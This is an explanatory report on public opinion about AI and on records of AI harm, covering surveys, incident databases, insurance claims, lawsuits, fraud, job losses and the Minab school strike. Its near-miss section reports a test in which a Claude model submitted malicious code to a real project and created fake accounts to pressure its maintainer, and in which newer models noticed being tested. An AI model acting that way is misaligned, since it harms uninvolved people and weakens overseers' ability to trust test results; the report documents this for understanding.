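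AI Impacts' survey showed that researchers can be optimistic about AI and still think the worst outcomes are possible. A member of the public who says AI concerns her may be thinking about her job or her children's schoolwork, and an expert who says it excites him may be thinking about new medicines. Despite their different answers, they could agree on the probability of a catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought a serious AI accident or attack was more likely than the public did, so the public is not more alarmed than experts in every respect.

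The size of the gap in optimism between experts and the public is uncertain. In Pew's survey, 56 per cent of experts expected a positive effect on the country, close to the 57.5 per cent on the institute's panel, but 17 per cent of the public did, far below the panel's 42 per cent. The panel answered later, and its members take part in regular forecasting surveys, which may make them unlike the general population. Different answer options may also have contributed, since 44 per cent of respondents in Pew's February 2026 survey chose "equally positive and negative" or "not sure" when asked about society.

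Experts have a professional interest in AI's success, so their optimism might reflect their position as well as their knowledge. British employers were also more optimistic than the public. Among employers, 48 per cent thought AI would create at least as many jobs as it destroyed, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Employers know what they are using AI for, but they also gain if it lets them do the same work with fewer people.

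### Concern and optimism in other countries

On 17 September 2026, Pew published a survey of 37 countries with the headline finding that more people expected AI to cause job loss than growth. Five days later, Gallup published its own survey of 37 countries, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026). In 34 of Gallup's countries, more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant, 2026).

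Both surveys can be right, because a person may like using a chatbot and still expect AI to eliminate jobs. Although Gallup found general optimism, Diego-Rosell also notes high levels of worry in Western countries. Pew's report, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), describes a mix of concern and excitement, with concern especially widespread in high-income countries.

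South Korea is the clearest example of people expecting economic harm from AI without being mainly concerned about it. The Russian news agency APN reports Pew's survey figures in *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), or "People around the world say what they expect from AI". In South Korea, 76 per cent expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, tied with Australia for the highest share in the survey. South Koreans were also the most likely to expect a wider gap between rich and poor, at 54 per cent. Yet more of them were excited about AI in daily life than concerned. Australians had almost the same expectations about jobs and inequality, but 53 per cent of them were mainly concerned, the highest share in the survey. The question about excitement and concern therefore doesn't show how much economic harm South Koreans expect.

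In the United States and Brazil, 52 per cent of people were mainly concerned, slightly fewer than in Australia. Nigeria was the only country where more people expected AI to create jobs than to destroy them, by 27 to 26 per cent. Excitement outweighed concern in Nigeria, Ghana, Israel and Bangladesh, but the excited group was below 30 per cent in each.

Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* found from Pew's 2025 data that people in richer countries tend to be more pessimistic about AI. This may be because more of them do office work that AI can already perform. GZERO Media (2026) reports that in another international poll, fears for white-collar and entry-level jobs were especially strong in advanced economies, and the United States and Canada had the most negative views of AI's effect on society. South Korea and Israel are wealthy exceptions, so income cannot be the whole explanation.

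Differences in interview methods could also explain part of the pattern. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which covered 25 countries in 2025, used telephone interviews in most of the richer countries but in-person interviews in Nigeria, Kenya, India and several others. Some people may be less willing to sound negative in person than on the telephone or on a web form. But this may not matter much, because about half of Brazilians, who were interviewed in person, were mainly concerned about AI, compared with only 16 per cent of South Koreans, who were interviewed by telephone.

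Ipsos asks people separately whether AI products and services make them nervous and whether they find them exciting, so one person can answer yes to both. In Ipsos' *The British reserve*, which draws on a survey of 32 countries, 62 per cent of Britons were nervous and 29 per cent were excited. Across all the countries, an average of 50 per cent were nervous, and people were almost evenly divided between excitement and nervousness. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), part of the university's annual report on AI, puts the nervous share at 52 per cent for 2025.

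Stanford HAI describes Southeast Asian countries as among the most optimistic in the world about AI. More than 80 per cent of respondents in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore said AI would profoundly change their lives within three to five years. That answer alone shows that they expect rapid change, but not necessarily that they are optimistic, because someone who expected to lose their job to AI could also give it.

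Low concern can also mean that people have not yet formed a view. In Pew's 2025 survey, about half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 14 per cent in India and 12 per cent in Kenya. In 15 of the 25 countries, the most common answer was the middle one, equal concern and excitement. In Bangladesh in 2026, only 10 per cent of people were more excited than concerned and even fewer were more concerned than excited, so more than 80 per cent must have leaned neither way or given no answer.

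## Records of harm: incidents, insurance claims, lawsuits and jobs

Evidence of the damage AI has already done comes from incident databases, insurance claims, court filings and employment figures rather than polls. These sources give very different pictures of the harm. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, lists 362 incidents for 2025, 55 per cent more than for 2024. Yet in November 2026 AI was not among the 20 largest causes of loss in Allianz Commercial's claims data. Most incidents never lead to a commercial insurance claim, and when AI does play a part in a claim, insurers often record it under another category.

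### How two databases collect incidents

The AI Incident Database began in 2020. Its editors manually review news articles, court filings and other public documents, and create an entry when a document describes a specific event in which an AI system contributed to harm or nearly did. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to exclude an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Articles about the same accident count as one incident, and a later lawsuit over it does not add another.

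A near miss counts as an incident only if something outside the system prevented the harm. Editors record an incident if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

Editors record allegations without investigating whether they are true. Each incident adds one to the total, however severe it is. The AI Incident Database's examples of incidents include an autonomous car that kills a pedestrian, a facial recognition system that leads to an innocent person's arrest, and a trading algorithm that sets off a market crash in which billions of dollars change hands.

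The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses software instead. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, of which roughly 1,000 concern AI. Language models label these events as incidents if AI led to actual harm or as hazards if it plausibly could have, and discard the rest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the monitor's highest monthly total as 435 incidents, in January 2026, and its six-month average as 326. In an average month, the monitor therefore finds nearly as many incidents as the AI Incident Database listed for all of 2025. The OECD's software processes news in many languages, while the database's editors work slowly and rely heavily on English-language news.

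The OECD's software can also count one event twice. It adds new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. News coverage of a trial held a year after a crash could be counted as a second incident. The OECD changed its sorting method in November 2024 and has been reprocessing older cases, so a jump in recorded incidents around that date may come from the software.

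These counts have no standard definition of an AI incident behind them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on one as of July 2025. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 entries and described ambiguities in how to index them. For example, a campaign of fake videos can have one entry for the whole campaign and others for individual videos.

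Yearly totals vary by publisher. Allianz Commercial uses figures from the AI Risk Initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which are higher than the AI Index's. The AI Index figure for 2023 in this table is calculated from a 56.4 per cent rise in 2024, which RockCyber's *AI Incident and Benchmark Trends* cites from the previous year's edition of the index.

| Source of the total | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
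|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, as reported in the AI Index | About 149 | 233 | 362 |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | 179 | 307 | 453 |

The MIT totals are 20 to 32 per cent higher, but both series grew to about two and a half times their 2023 level. Stanford HAI notes that the AI Incident Database keeps adding incidents to past years, so the total for 2023 is not final.

### Why a total is not a rate

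The number of AI incidents more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, but the number per million weekly ChatGPT users fell by 70 per cent, from about 1.5 to 0.45. These rates divide the AI Index's incident totals by the weekly users of ChatGPT alone, which rose from 100 million in 2023 to more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025).

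ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). With that many users, 2026 would bring about 540 incidents at the 2025 rate per user, and about 1,800 at the 2023 rate. A total of 700 would be a record, and newspapers could report it as a surge, even though the rate per user would be less than half that of 2023.

The calculation does not show that AI has become safer. Many incidents involve self-driving cars, facial recognition or other companies' chatbots, and the victim of a fake video may never have used AI. Each kind of harm needs its own measure of use, such as miles driven for cars. In aviation, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. Investigators examine air crashes closely, and airlines know how far their passengers fly. For most uses of AI, the list of harms is incomplete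 and only the companies know how much people use the systems.

Total harm could have grown even if harm per user fell. With eight times as many users, total harm would have stayed level only if harm per user had dropped by seven-eighths. Total harm from chatbots has therefore probably grown since 2023, but the incident counts cannot show by how much.

Journalists' interest in AI also affects the counts. If AI harms 10,000 people every year and newspapers report 1% of cases, a database built from news will list 100 incidents a year. If editors become more interested in AI and report 2%, the database will list 200, even though no more people were harmed. The OECD's monitor includes only events that its news supplier has tagged with AI-related terms, so its total can also rise when reporters write "AI" where they used to write "computer error".

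*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the OECD's cases into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and finds that the share of coverage has risen for some themes and fallen for others. A theme that loses coverage has not necessarily become less harmful. Atherton and McGregor warn that harm inside private organisations and harm to marginalised groups may go unrecorded, and that wealthy countries and famous companies are probably overrepresented.

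A survey of companies is less exposed to this problem because it asks firms directly. In the survey that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey, 8 per cent of organisations reported an AI incident in 2024, and the share was the same in 2025. Among those affected, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent, while the share with one or two fell from 42 to 29 per cent. The remaining group, which would include firms with more than five, shrank from 28 to 21 per cent, so the average may not have risen. Companies may fail to notice incidents or choose not to report them, and the survey left out China. Even so, the unchanged 8 per cent is a reason to doubt that incidents at companies rose as fast as those in the AI Incident Database, which increased by 55 per cent.

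### Insurance claims and the "grey area"

An insurance claim is usually better evidence than a news report, because the insurer has a financial reason to check the loss before paying. Allianz reported in July 2026 that, on claims data alone, AI would not yet rank among the main causes of loss. On 19 November its commercial division published a report on loss scenarios, and the press release, carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), puts AI outside the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers. Allianz Commercial is following AI-related claims worth millions of euros, and it expects that cases like the largest of them could cost the industry around $100 million. It puts insured losses from severe thunderstorms and similar weather at $208 billion over three years, so it would take about 700 losses of $100 million to match an average year of those storms.

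The November report divides AI losses into four types. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) gives examples of each.

| Type of loss | AI's part in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The system's own error causes the harm | A driver-assistance system allegedly fails to detect a vehicle in a truck's blind spot |
| AI-related | AI is an important factor in a business or legal failure | Investors sue executives for overstating what their AI can do |
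| AI-accelerated | Criminals use AI to do more damage | A fake video call persuades an employee to transfer money |
| AI-dependency | Something else fails, and reliance on AI makes the loss worse | A retailer's warehouses fall back on paper when an outage stops the platform that runs its AI |

Many of these losses are hard to see in claims data. Insurers usually file them under cyber, product liability, crime or directors' liability, and most have no way to record AI's role. Employees also use AI tools without telling anyone. Even when a company is known to have used AI, Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* points out, it can be difficult to show why the system reached a particular decision. Allianz attributes much of the gap between its claims data and its customers' concern to this "grey area".

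A hypothetical example shows how much recorded AI losses could differ from the losses AI added. An insurer pays 1,000 cyber claims of $1 million each. Criminals used AI in 300 of the attacks, but investigators can prove it in only ten, so the records show $10 million of AI losses. If 200 of the 300 attacks would have succeeded without AI, then AI added $100 million of losses. That is ten times the recorded amount, but only a third of the $300 million paid for all attacks involving AI.

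Allianz Commercial's categories could correct the first error but also produce the second. In the retailer's case, the AI worked properly until the outage. When executives exaggerate what their AI can do, investors lose money because of the exaggeration, and the software may have harmed nobody. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to list an event merely because an organisation calls its program AI. An insurer has good reason to count both the outage and the exaggeration, since it may have to pay for them, but a total that includes them does not measure the harm AI systems cause.

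Michael Daum, who leads Allianz Commercial's work on AI claims, calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but his company sells cover against such losses, and nobody can check until insurers consistently record AI's role in claims. Allianz is building a system to do that. When insurers adopt such systems, recorded AI losses will jump even if actual losses stay the same.

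Claims data also leave out losses that insurance doesn't cover. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The settlement is 15 times the $100 million loss that Allianz Commercial considers possible. In its share prospectus, Anthropic also warns that a catastrophe could cost more than insurers can pay.

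### Lawsuits as a record of harm

Court filings are public and dated, so lawsuits are easier to count than most harms. Hinton reports that artists and media companies had filed 115 intellectual property suits against AI developers by mid-2026. Investors filed seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 16 in 2025 and 22 in the first eight months of 2026, a pace of about 33 a year. The 2026 figure comes from a different publication than the earlier ones, so some of the rise may be due to differences in what each publication counted.

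However, a lawsuit is an accusation, and the number filed depends on lawyers' fees, the chance of a large settlement and whether earlier plaintiffs have won, as well as on how many people were harmed. Most of the copyright and securities suits concern companies' conduct, such as copying books or misleading shareholders. They reflect real harm from the AI industry but provide little evidence about whether the systems themselves are dangerous.

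### Suicides and delusions

Lawsuits over deaths and mental illness concern how AI systems behave. Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports allegations that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Character.AI, which offers AI companions, faced suits over the deaths of underage users before it announced its bankruptcy in October.

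The best evidence that a chatbot contributed to a death is the conversation. A court can read what the system wrote and when, which is seldom possible for a remark by a friend or a classmate. If a chatbot gave a suicidal person practical help, or told them to hide their plans from their family, its part would be hard to dismiss as a coincidence. Research on companion chatbots makes such exchanges plausible. Stanford HAI describes a study of more than 35,000 conversation excerpts from an online community for users of Replika, a companion app. The study identified six kinds of harm, including self-inflicted harm, to which chatbots could contribute as instigators or enablers. The excerpts are evidence that these exchanges happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because users chose which conversations to post.

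A person's use of a chatbot shortly before suicide is, by itself, weak evidence that the chatbot contributed. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users died at that rate, there would be more than 100,000 suicides among them each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Many of those people would have used it in their last weeks, and some would have told it about their despair. Suicide also usually has several causes, and a plaintiff's lawyers will emphasise the defendant's part in the complaint. OpenAI has responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

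By the same arithmetic, if ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 1 per cent, about 1,000 more people would die each year, but many of those deaths might never lead to a lawsuit and national statistics would hardly change. An equal reduction in risk would save about as many lives, also without leaving a record. Researchers could learn more by comparing similar users before and after a company changes how its chatbot responds to people in distress. Until someone does, the cases suggest that chatbots may have contributed to particular deaths, but they don't show whether chatbots have raised or lowered the number of suicides overall.

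### Fraud with AI's help

The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers about a million complaints to the internet crime centre of the FBI, the US police agency, with total losses of $20.9 billion. For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints related to AI. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or about 4 per cent of total losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Criminals use AI to hold thousands of convincing conversations at once, or to make videos in which a celebrity appears to recommend a scheme.

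The true figure could well be higher. The FBI labelled complaints as AI-related if they mentioned AI, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, and a victim who believed a cloned voice may never learn that it was a clone. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI was involved. Businesses can also leave the amount blank. In ransomware attacks, criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The FBI's table shows 16 AI-related ransomware complaints with total losses of $0. Those victims may still have lost work, customers and equipment, which the FBI does not normally include in its ransomware figures.

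But AI did not cause all of the $893 million in losses. Some victims would have fallen for an ordinary scam email. If the label covers every complaint that mentions AI, the total may also include money lost by people who bought shares in a fake AI company from a swindler who used no AI.

The longer record offers little evidence that AI is the main reason internet crime has grown. Reported losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, an average of 57 per cent a year, and almost all of that rise came before ChatGPT. From 2022 to 2025 they rose by about 27 per cent a year, although the average yearly increase in dollars grew from about $3 billion to $3.5 billion. AI may have kept losses growing when they would otherwise have levelled off, but fraudsters had already found other ways to expand.

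AI's role in causing harm can be much clearer in individual cases than in the totals. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost £20 million after a fake video call deceived an employee in Hong Kong. That fraud depended on AI, although a criminal might have stolen the money another way.

### Missing white-collar jobs

Neither incident database is designed to record jobs that employers didn't create because of AI. Editors need a specific event with an identifiable victim, and a graduate who missed out on a job because of AI doesn't know that AI was the reason. Economists have to look for such losses in employment statistics.

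In a November 2026 report, RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the American labour market, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

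The split between the two kinds of work is the best evidence that AI played a part. A general slowdown would normally hurt builders and nurses as well as office workers, whereas current AI systems mostly do office work. The lack of layoffs also fits, because a company that expects AI to take over junior tasks can stop recruiting long before it dismisses anyone.

The timing fits an AI explanation less well, because the decline began in the spring of 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT appeared, when few companies could have reorganised their work around it. Interest rates had also risen steeply, and many technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. AI could still have deepened or prolonged a decline that began for other reasons.

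The figure of 1.5 million also depends on the trend that the researchers project. A country that starts with 50 million white-collar jobs would have 54.7 million after six years if the number grew by 1.5 per cent a year, and 53.1 million if it grew by 1 per cent. Changing the assumed growth rate by half a percentage point therefore changes the estimated shortfall by 1.6 million jobs. The fall of 700,000 since April 2023 is a firmer number because it does not depend on a projection.

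Some employers link job cuts directly to AI. *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (Kahl, 2026) reports that Allianz's travel insurance and assistance business plans to cut up to 1,800 jobs as it adopts AI. An announcement like this is better evidence of cause than a national trend, since the company knows its own plans. But managers may prefer to credit new technology for cuts they would have made anyway, and 1,800 jobs are about 0.1 per cent of the American gap. To separate AI from other causes, economists could compare companies that adopted it early with similar ones that did not, or office jobs that AI does well with those it does badly.

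### The Minab school strike

The deadliest event in which AI may have played a part was a strike on a school in the city of Minab during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The strike killed about 120 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

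The case against AI rests mainly on speed. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many teams can work at the same time, so this isn't how long anyone spent on the school. But the pace leaves fewer chances to notice that a building's use has changed. If a slower process would have caught the mistake, AI was part of the cause even if the software made no error.

However, outdated intelligence could have misled human planners just as easily, and armed forces bombed the wrong buildings long before they had AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had in the strike, according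 to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). AI could still be a cause even if a human made the final decision, because a person who approves a machine's suggestion in seconds may add very little judgement. Investigators would need to know who or what first proposed the target, which warnings reached the people who approved it, and how long they had to decide.

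### Near misses

What we can learn from a near miss depends on what prevented the harm. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, was running a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

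The testers had given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against cyberattacks, so the incident does not show how often Claude would do this for an ordinary customer. But the institute could replay the scenario, which is impossible with a war or a death. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, even though it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. Mistaking a real target for a pretend one therefore does not fully explain the attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes it harder to know whether they would behave as well outside a test.

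AI played a very different part in the second near miss, helping security researchers find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. The researchers found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI's and Google's models, The Next Web reports in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026, but news of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that criminals using AI would attack before websites could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass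 attacks remain elusive* (2026).

This episode could be seen as a disaster that AI nearly caused or as one that it helped prevent. Without AI, the flaws might have stayed hidden for years, or a criminal might have found them first. A database that counted the episode only as an AI incident would leave out the harm that AI may have helped prevent.

Counts of near misses are even less reliable than counts of harm, because an organisation that narrowly avoids an accident can often keep it quiet, while an injured person has a reason to complain. The public knows about the July incident largely because the institute and Anthropic published accounts of it. If more organisations test AI systems and report what they find, known near misses will rise even if the systems become safer.

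### Which harms the records capture well

The records are most reliable where AI's role is obvious and documented, as with the number of lawsuits filed, large settlements and thefts such as the one from Arup. These cases prove that AI can already cause serious losses, but they are too few and too unusual to show how common such losses are.

Records probably undercount fraud, insured business losses and harm inside private organisations. Victims often don't know AI was involved, and those who do may have no reason to report it. Small harms to many people are also easy to miss, because a slight change in the risk of suicide or the chance of being hired leaves no individual case to enter in a database.

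AI may get too much of the blame when harm is well documented but has several possible causes. The deaths in Minab and the fall in white-collar employment are both real, but without AI each could have been anywhere from just as large to much smaller. The lack of proof doesn't show that AI played no part, but blaming it for all of either harm would exaggerate what is known.

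## How concern has moved over time, set against events and AI capability

The AI Incident Database lists more than twice as many incidents for 2025 as for 2023. Over the same two years, the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about AI fell from 52 to 50 per cent. That share had risen by 14 points between two surveys less than eight months apart, in late 2022 and mid-2023. Other measures of concern moved at different times, and some fell before they rose again.

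Pollsters have to ask the same question repeatedly to find a trend. Our World in Data says comparable long-run opinion data on AI is rare, and counts two YouGov surveys among the exceptions. In one, YouGov has asked working Americans since January 2021 how worried they are about their own jobs being automated. Many other series began after ChatGPT appeared, so they can't show what people thought before it.

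### The jump between 2022 and 2023

Pew has asked about concern and excitement every year since 2021. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results for all six years.

| Stronger feeling about AI | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Both equal | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
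| Excitement | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, so that year's figures are not strictly comparable with the later ones. This makes little difference to the overall pattern, because the jump in concern came between 2022 and 2023. In that time the group that felt both concerned and excited shrank by ten points and the excited group by five, so most of the newly concerned had probably felt both ways before.

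Pew ran its 2022 survey in December, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its 2023 survey around the start of August. In between, millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time, and OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model. Thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Opinion changed within those eight months, but the surveys can't separate the effect of the new technology from that of the public warnings.

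The concerned share rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and by 16 points among those aged 50 and over, although younger adults are much more likely to use ChatGPT. If unpleasant experiences with chatbots had caused the rise, we would expect it to be largest among the young. This is limited evidence, but it suggests that hearing about AI probably mattered at least as much as using it.

### What six readings can show about cause

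AI capability, incident counts and concern have all risen since 2021, but that is very weak evidence that one drives another. Any quantity that grows by the same amount every year, such as the age of a child born in 2020, has a correlation of 0.82 with Pew's six figures on concern, where 1 would be a perfect match. That passes the usual test of statistical significance. From 2023 onwards, however, the correlation is about −0.1. The whole relationship comes from a single jump in concern, so there is only one event to explain.

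The years after 2023 are more informative, because capability and incident counts kept climbing while Pew's figure stayed level. Greater press interest may explain some of the rise in incident counts. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmark results into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a data insight from September 2026, it estimated that the best model's score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the score would have risen roughly 25 points by the time of Pew's June 2026 survey. Over almost the same period, the concerned share went from 51 to 52 per cent.

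These figures count against the idea that concern rises in step with capability. However, few people follow benchmark scores, and someone who uses a chatbot for recipes may not notice that it has improved at advanced mathematics or programming. The public might still react to occasional changes that anyone can see, such as the arrival of ChatGPT, which was the clearest example.

A flat line in Pew's survey doesn't necessarily mean that worry has stayed constant either. The question records only which feeling is stronger, so the 52 per cent who were already more concerned than excited in 2023 could all have become much more worried without changing the result. The 37 per cent who chose the middle answer could also have become more worried and still chosen it.

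Concern also moved in opposite directions in two age groups, which Pew's overall figure does not show. Among adults under 30, the concerned share rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell every year, from 59 to 47 per cent. Each group makes up roughly a fifth to a quarter of American adults, so the two changes almost cancel out. Both are larger than chance would normally produce. A cause common to both groups, such as a better model, could explain these changes only if the groups reacted to it differently. Young people starting their careers have had particular reasons to worry about work, but the decline in the older group is harder to explain.

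### Rising expectations of job loss

Pew's respondents became more pessimistic about employment while their general concern stayed level. Gallup (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) also repeated a question about jobs, and both found a rise.

| Pollster | Period asked about | Earlier share expecting fewer jobs | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
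| Gallup | 10 years | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac | None given | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |

Gallup's earlier readings were around 75 per cent, so its figure dipped slightly before rising. The rise was steepest among young adults. In Pew's survey the share of under-30s expecting fewer jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent in two years, and in Gallup's it rose from 62 to 75 per cent in one year.

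By contrast, YouGov (2026) found no significant change between September 2025 and February 2026, when 63 per cent of Americans said they expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Quinnipiac's 14-point rise covers a longer period, so the two polls could both be right if most of the change came before September 2025. Recruitment may also explain the difference, since YouGov, unlike Quinnipiac, uses an opt-in panel. Without a Quinnipiac survey from autumn 2025, we can't tell which explanation is better.

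Workers also grew more worried about their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's surveys, the share of employed people who were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete fell from 24 per cent in May 2023 to 21 per cent in April 2025, then rose to 30 per cent in March 2026. Even then, seven in ten were not worried about their own job, although the same proportion of adults expected fewer jobs in general.

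### Expected harm in daily life

Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Quinnipiac's respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44 to 55 per cent. The share expecting more good than harm fell from 38 to 34 per cent, and the share with no opinion fell from 18 to 11 per cent. Much of the increase may therefore have come from people who previously had no opinion, and a smaller part from people who had expected more good than harm.

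More people expected AI to harm them, but answers to Quinnipiac's other questions suggest that their own experience had not become much worse. In both surveys 21 per cent said that AI affected their daily lives a lot, and about three-quarters said they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever. The share who used AI to research topics that interested them rose from 37 to 51 per cent.

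The apparent trend in Gallup's question about harm depends heavily on the starting year. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40 per cent in 2023, 31 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026. The 2026 figure is eight points higher than in 2025 but almost the same as in 2023. In July 2026, Semafor described the rise as following two years of improving attitudes.

Before this rise, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 2023 to 2025, even though AI systems were improving quickly and both recorded incidents and the number of users were growing. Perhaps the shock of 2023 wore off, or people found the chatbots useful and saw no disaster.

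### Concern about extinction, and a new political divide

Concern about extinction fell and rose in a similar way. In April 2023, 46 per cent of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI could end the human race. By late 2024 the share had fallen to 36 per cent, and it has risen since. The ten-point fall is too large to be explained by chance in samples of about 1,000 people.

Question order is also unlikely to explain the high starting point. After criticism of its first April poll, YouGov ran another that dropped a question about machines becoming more intelligent than people and moved one about pausing AI research to after the question on extinction. The new poll also asked about the end of humanity from any cause before mentioning AI as a possible cause. The result was about the same.

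Political identity has become a strong influence on concern since then. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. Both groups lived through the same AI progress, so capability alone can't explain why their levels of concern diverged.

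One possible explanation is that people look to politicians they trust when judging a risk they can't assess themselves. President Trump has played down fears about AI, which could have kept conservative concern from rising. But the two groups may also follow different news, and YouGov's figures can't separate these influences.

The size of the partisan divide depends on the question. In an Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September 2026, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Concern about AI's effect on jobs is much less partisan, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports it in both parties. Republicans remained the most trusting political group in Gallup's survey, but their trust fell from 41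 to 35 per cent in a year, the largest decline of any party group.

### September 2026, day by day

In September 2026 a public warning about AI reached an unusually large audience, and pollsters soon asked people about it. That makes it the best opportunity since 2023 to see whether a warning changes opinion.

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI (Huamani, 2026), and he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He wrote in the post that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He added that colleagues who sounded calm in the press expressed fear in private.

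Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right about what developers believed. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, another research leader at the company, also confirmed that AI developers believed their technology could cause extinction.

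The national press covered the story the next day. By the afternoon of 10 September, Coxon's post had more than 150 million views (Forlini, 2026), a figure that includes repeat views and many from outside the United States. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) finds it puzzling that other people had given much the same warning before and attracted far less attention.

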